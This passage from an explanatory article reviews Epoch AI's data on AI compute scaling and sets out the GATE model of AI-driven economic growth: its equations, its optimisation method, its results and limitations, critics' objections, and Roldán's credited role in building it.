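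Chip supply has grown about as fast as the 2024 report projected. The report assumed that the number of new chips would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that new chips would get 44% faster each year, which implies that their total computing power multiplies by 1.9 to 2.9 annually. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You in October 2026, found that it had multiplied by about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. Epoch AI notes some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

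### Have companies stopped making bigger models?

The main challenge to both reports came in 2025, when AI companies began to get better results without much larger training runs. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 disappointed many people despite its size. OpenAI then used less compute for the initial training of GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5. If the company had kept making each GPT about 100 times larger than the last, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP. Companies were using their compute to run experiments, teach existing models to reason and serve customers. If they keep doing so, total spending could continue to rise while the largest training run stops growing.

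You's reply was that this was a pause. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used around half of them for three months. That would have been "pretty irresponsible" for a company that also had to serve customers. Training for reasoning had offered similar gains for far less money, but its cost was rising so quickly that the advantage would soon shrink. He expected an initial training run to first reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 2027.

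This contradicts the claim that scaling is over, but it also implies a delay. If training compute grows by 4 times a year from GPT-4, it reaches 10²⁷ FLOP around the start of 2026. If the first such run comes in mid-2027, training compute would have to grow by about 4.5 times a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. The comparison is a little unfair to You, because he was talking only about initial training. Epoch's database also counts later training of the same model, including training for reasoning, so total training compute could pass 10²⁷ FLOP earlier. That total excludes experiments and everyday use.

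Money has been less of an obstacle than it looked in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists an estimate by You that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending was quadrupling each year, and OpenAI's was tripling. Industry-wide investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026.

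A harder problem is that leading companies have been increasing their computing faster than the world has been adding chips, which they can do only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. They have also lengthened training runs by a factor of about 1.4 each year, but Epoch AI expects this to end around 2027, when runs reach about nine months. A company does better to wait for improved chips and methods than to train for longer than that.

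You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the computing power of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. In an example in his May 2026 article, they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples. They would then hold about 80% of it within five years. For them to keep quadrupling after that, the whole industry would have to more than double its investment each year, which You thinks is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. In this example, the two companies could keep growing at this rate until about 2030, the year the August 2024 projection ends.

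## What is the GATE model of AI and the economy, and what was his part in it?

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) simulates how investment in AI could automate work and speed up economic growth. Epoch released it on 21 March 2025, with a web playground and a technical paper by nine authors, including Roldán. Like the Full Takeoff Model, it has a feedback loop in which AI helps to pay for its own development. The main difference is that spending in the Full Takeoff Model follows rules Davidson wrote in advance, such as the date when investors "wake up". GATE instead calculates the best possible investment plan and assumes that the world follows it.

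### From investment to output

The first of GATE's three modules turns money into effective compute. In its documentation, Epoch AI defines this as:

C = Q × S

C is the effective compute available in a year, Q is the number of FLOP that the world's AI chips can perform in that year, and S is the efficiency of algorithms, which starts at 1 in 2025. Better algorithms raise the effective compute of every existing chip at once, but better chip designs only help when someone buys the new chips.

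Spending on research raises efficiency. For chips, the formula is:

growth rate of H = θ × R^λ / H^φ

H is the number of FLOP per year that a dollar's worth of chips provides, and R is annual spending on chip research. The constant θ makes initial growth match the real rate. A small λ means that extra spending adds little, because researchers duplicate each other's work, and a large φ means that new ideas quickly get harder to find. The same formula, with different constants, applies to algorithms. The program also slows progress as technology nears its limits. By default, algorithms can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as in 2025. After a hundredfold gain, halfway on a logarithmic scale, they improve at half the rate they otherwise would.

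In GATE, expanding the supply of chips quickly is expensive. With the default settings, adding as many chips in a year as the world already has costs ten times what it would without supply bottlenecks. The world also loses 30% of its computing hardware each year to wear and obsolescence.

The second module determines how much work AI can do. GATE arranges all paid tasks in order of difficulty and calculates the share that AI can automate:

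f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C* − log C₀) / (log C₁ − log C₀)

Here f is the automatable share and C* is the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted upwards because a model can do more if it has longer to reason. Below C₀ the share stays at about 10%, and at C₁ it reaches 100%. The default for C₁ is 10^36.5 FLOP, which comes from Cotra's comparisons with the brain and evolution. C₀ works out at about 10^30.6, so each tenfold increase between the two automates another 15% of tasks. Longer reasoning can stand in for roughly 300 times more training, so a training run of 10³⁴ effective FLOP would be enough to automate everything. But the extra reasoning makes the AI take more computing to run, and a task that needs ten times as much training as the model has had takes 100 times as much computing to perform.

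In GATE, computing that isn't used to train AI is used to run "digital workers". The number of workers on a task is the computing assigned to it divided by the computing one worker needs. Epoch's default values for one worker range from 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest task, based on early programs that read printed characters, to 10²⁴ for the hardest, based on estimates for the human brain. The 10²⁸ FLOP that Epoch assumes were available in 2025 could run ten trillion workers on the easiest task, but only 10,000 on the hardest.

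The third module converts labour into world output:

Y = A × L^0.65 × K^0.35

Y is output, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, and A is a constant for general productivity. L is effective labour, which combines human and digital work on all tasks. As in Davidson's model, the tasks that still need people limit the gains from automation. With unlimited digital workers for half of all tasks, effective labour would rise about 5.8-fold, compared with eightfold under Davidson's default. Users can also add a factor for land and natural resources, which the default settings leave out.

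Part of the output then pays for more chips, research and ordinary capital, and the cycle starts again.

### How the program finds the best plan

In GATE, an imagined planner makes all the decisions on behalf of an average household. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch, notes that a competitive economy with sufficiently complete markets would make the same decisions without a planner, except for differences caused by the spillover effects of research.

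The planner tries to make this sum as large as possible:

V = Σ e^(−(β − g)(t − 1)) × (c^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η), for years t = 1 to 160

V is the total value of the plan and c is consumption per person in year t. β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, 5% a year by default, and g is population growth, 0.25%. η determines how much less an extra dollar is worth to richer people. At the default of 1.45, doubling someone's consumption divides the value of their next dollar by about 2.7.

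Each year, the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, chip research and research on algorithms, and divides computing between training and running AI. Each set of shares must add up to 100%, so the last share in each follows from the others. That leaves five free choices a year, or 800 over 160 years.

No formula gives the best 800 numbers, so the program finds them by gradient descent, the method that developers also use to train AI models:

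1. It starts with a guess for all 800 numbers.
2. It simulates 160 years with them and calculates V.
3. It works out how a small change in each number would affect V.
4. It moves all the numbers slightly in the direction that increases V.
5. It repeats this until further changes barely help or it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

Once the program has the shares, standard formulas give the best way to spread digital and human workers across tasks, so it doesn't have to search for it. To keep the calculation manageable, the program also replaces the continuous range of tasks with 20 steps for digital workers and 100 for human ones.

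GATE normally simulates 160 years but reports only the first 80. A planner who knew the simulation ended in year 80 would have no reason to invest shortly before then and would spend everything on consumption. The extra 80 years keep this distortion out of the reported results. Because of discounting, consumption in year 160 counts for about one two-thousandth as much as consumption in year 1, and the developers found that extending the simulation further made almost no difference.

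But gradient descent can fail. It may settle on a plan that is better than all similar plans but worse than some very different one, or run out of rounds too early. In an older version of the documentation, Epoch AI warned that some combinations of inputs give unreliable results, and suggested changing the inputs slightly to see whether the results changed a lot. A large change would probably be caused by the search rather than the economics. The technical paper went online with a drafting note still in the passage on this search, a suggestion to describe any safeguard against getting stuck.

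Users can switch on three additions that make the simulated economy more cautious:

- **Investor uncertainty.** The planner doesn't know how many tasks AI will ever be able to do. For example, it might start with a 50% chance that automation will stop at half of all tasks, and drop that possibility once AI passes the halfway mark.
- **Research spillovers.** Companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, because competitors learn from it. To represent this, the planner underestimates the returns to research by a factor that the user chooses, and never finds out.
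- **No job changes.** Workers whose tasks AI takes over can't move to other tasks. By default, they move instantly and at no cost.

### Investment and growth in the simulations

Epoch AI announced the model in *GATE* (2025), which gives three main results. Investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. Even with modest returns to research, the world could gather enough effective compute within two decades to automate most tasks, assuming that AI can eventually do every task if it has enough compute. During automation, the economy would grow by 6% to 60% a year, or 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3%.

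Three months later, two of the developers, Potlogea and Ho (2025), wrote in *AI and explosive growth redux* that they were surprised by how soon growth accelerated in the model. With default settings, growth could exceed 20% a year when AI had automated only 30% of tasks. "Explosive" growth of more than 30% a year required automating 50% to 70% of tasks.

The production formula shows why growth can be so fast so early. With plenty of digital workers for every automated task, raising the automated share of tasks from 10% to 30% increases effective labour by about 90%. Output then rises by about half, even with no additional capital. An economy that made this change in two or three years would grow by 15% to 23% a year.

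In the default simulation, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely. They then switched on all three additions, so that the planner underestimated the returns to research tenfold and assigned a 50% chance to automation stopping at 30% of tasks. Growth was slower, but it still reached 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

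The investment results are harder to believe. In the default simulation, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output. Epoch's estimate of actual spending on AI computing in 2024, which the model uses as an input, is about $200 billion. The simulated investment is so high because the model assumes that AI is certain to do all human work eventually, and bringing that date forward is worth an enormous amount. Adding research spillovers and investor uncertainty only reduces the initial share from 24% of output to about 15%.

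Potlogea and Ho did not know why the gap was so large. They suggested that investors might fear regulation or taxes, doubt that robots will be affordable, or follow the crowd. They also acknowledged that the model could be wrong in ways that investors can see. Even so, they took the result as some evidence that the world was investing too little in AI. This evidence is weak, because the model's figure for investment in 2025 is one of its few results that anyone can already check, and it is off by a factor of about 100.

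GATE's results depend on the model's assumptions, and Epoch AI warns against reading them as its own forecasts. It considers the general patterns more reliable than the numbers.

### What the model leaves out

Many of GATE's inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. In Epoch's experience, the ones that matter most are the returns to research and the two that link effective compute to automation. These are some of the defaults and the ranges that Epoch considers plausible:

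| Input | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Effective FLOP to automate every task | 10^36.5 | 10³³ to 10⁴¹ |
| Part of the distance from 2025 training runs to full automation over which automation rises | 55% | 40% to 80% |
| Maximum gain from better algorithms | 10,000 times | 100 to 10¹² times |
| FLOP per year to run one worker on the hardest task | 10²⁴ | 10²² to 10²⁶ |
| Substitution between tasks (more negative means tighter bottlenecks) | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 |

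The model's substitution parameter measures how easily one task can replace another, but its default value comes from research on how easily capital can replace labour across a whole economy.

GATE also has no limit on training data, so it may automate tasks too quickly. It doesn't separate mental from physical work, so digital workers can take over manual jobs without robots. It leaves out the time that signals take to pass between chips. The technical paper cites research suggesting that these delays could severely limit training somewhere between 10²⁸ and 10³¹ FLOP. With the default settings, full automation requires a training run of at least 10³⁰ actual FLOP, even after the maximum improvement in algorithms.

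Other omissions make the model's predictions too conservative. General productivity never improves in GATE, so AI can't speed up growth by making discoveries in medicine or materials. The developers left out productivity growth partly because it could make simulated consumption grow without limit, which their solution method can't handle. Some AI researchers also object that GATE rules out a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own algorithms without many more chips. Potlogea and Ho explain that GATE could produce such rapid progress only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, such as 1,000% a year.

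Economists have mostly worried about the opposite error. The hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* joked that the 23% growth figure nearly made them fall out of their chairs. A more specific objection concerns Baumol effects. When some goods become very cheap, people spend more of their income on things that are still expensive to produce, and these hold back overall growth. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *On not feeling the AGI* argued that GATE excludes by design the version of this effect that growth economists emphasise.

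Potlogea and Ho consider Baumol effects overrated, because growth in their simulations usually took off even when they made the bottlenecks between tasks much tighter. This only partly answers the commenter, because GATE has bottlenecks between tasks but only one kind of output, so consumers in the model can't shift their spending towards goods that AI struggles to make. The technical paper lists this as a possible future addition.

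Golub was much more positive. He called GATE "an impressive achievement" and recommended publishing it, particularly because it distinguishes between better chips and better algorithms. His main concern was that the model uses a single fixed number to represent how human and AI work fit together, a relationship that will probably change. AI systems that now do routine work for experienced staff might later supervise or replace them. He thought many of the model's qualitative predictions could be fragile if the number varied over time or between parts of the economy. The developers acknowledge this limitation in the technical paper. They also accept that people may find new kinds of work as AI takes over old ones, which GATE's fixed set of tasks doesn't allow.

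Golub also wanted the model to include taxes and subsidies, since governments could use either to change how fast AI develops. The spillover option assumes that companies do too little research because others share the benefits. He pointed out that companies also create dangers for others, such as biological hazards or political instability, so slowing AI research might be good for society.

### Roldán's credits

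The technical paper divides its nine authors into two groups. The six "core contributors" are Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea, Tamay Besiroglu, Anson Ho, Jaime Sevilla and Matthew Barnett. Roldán is in the other group, for engineering and playground development, with Matej Vrzala and Robert Sandler. According to the paper, he "led the engineering efforts, overseeing the technical development of the model".

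In its documentation, Epoch AI describes his role more modestly, saying he "provided technical support on the development of the model". The older version has the same wording. Epoch gives no reason for the difference, and it describes the six core contributors' work almost identically in the paper and the documentation.

Both sets of credits connect Roldán with the technical development of the model itself. According to them, Vrzala built the playground, and Erdil started the project, wrote the first prototype and played a central role in the theory. Sevilla also contributed to the engineering, while Ho and Barnett worked on the values of the inputs. Neither set of credits links Roldán to the input values or the economic assumptions.
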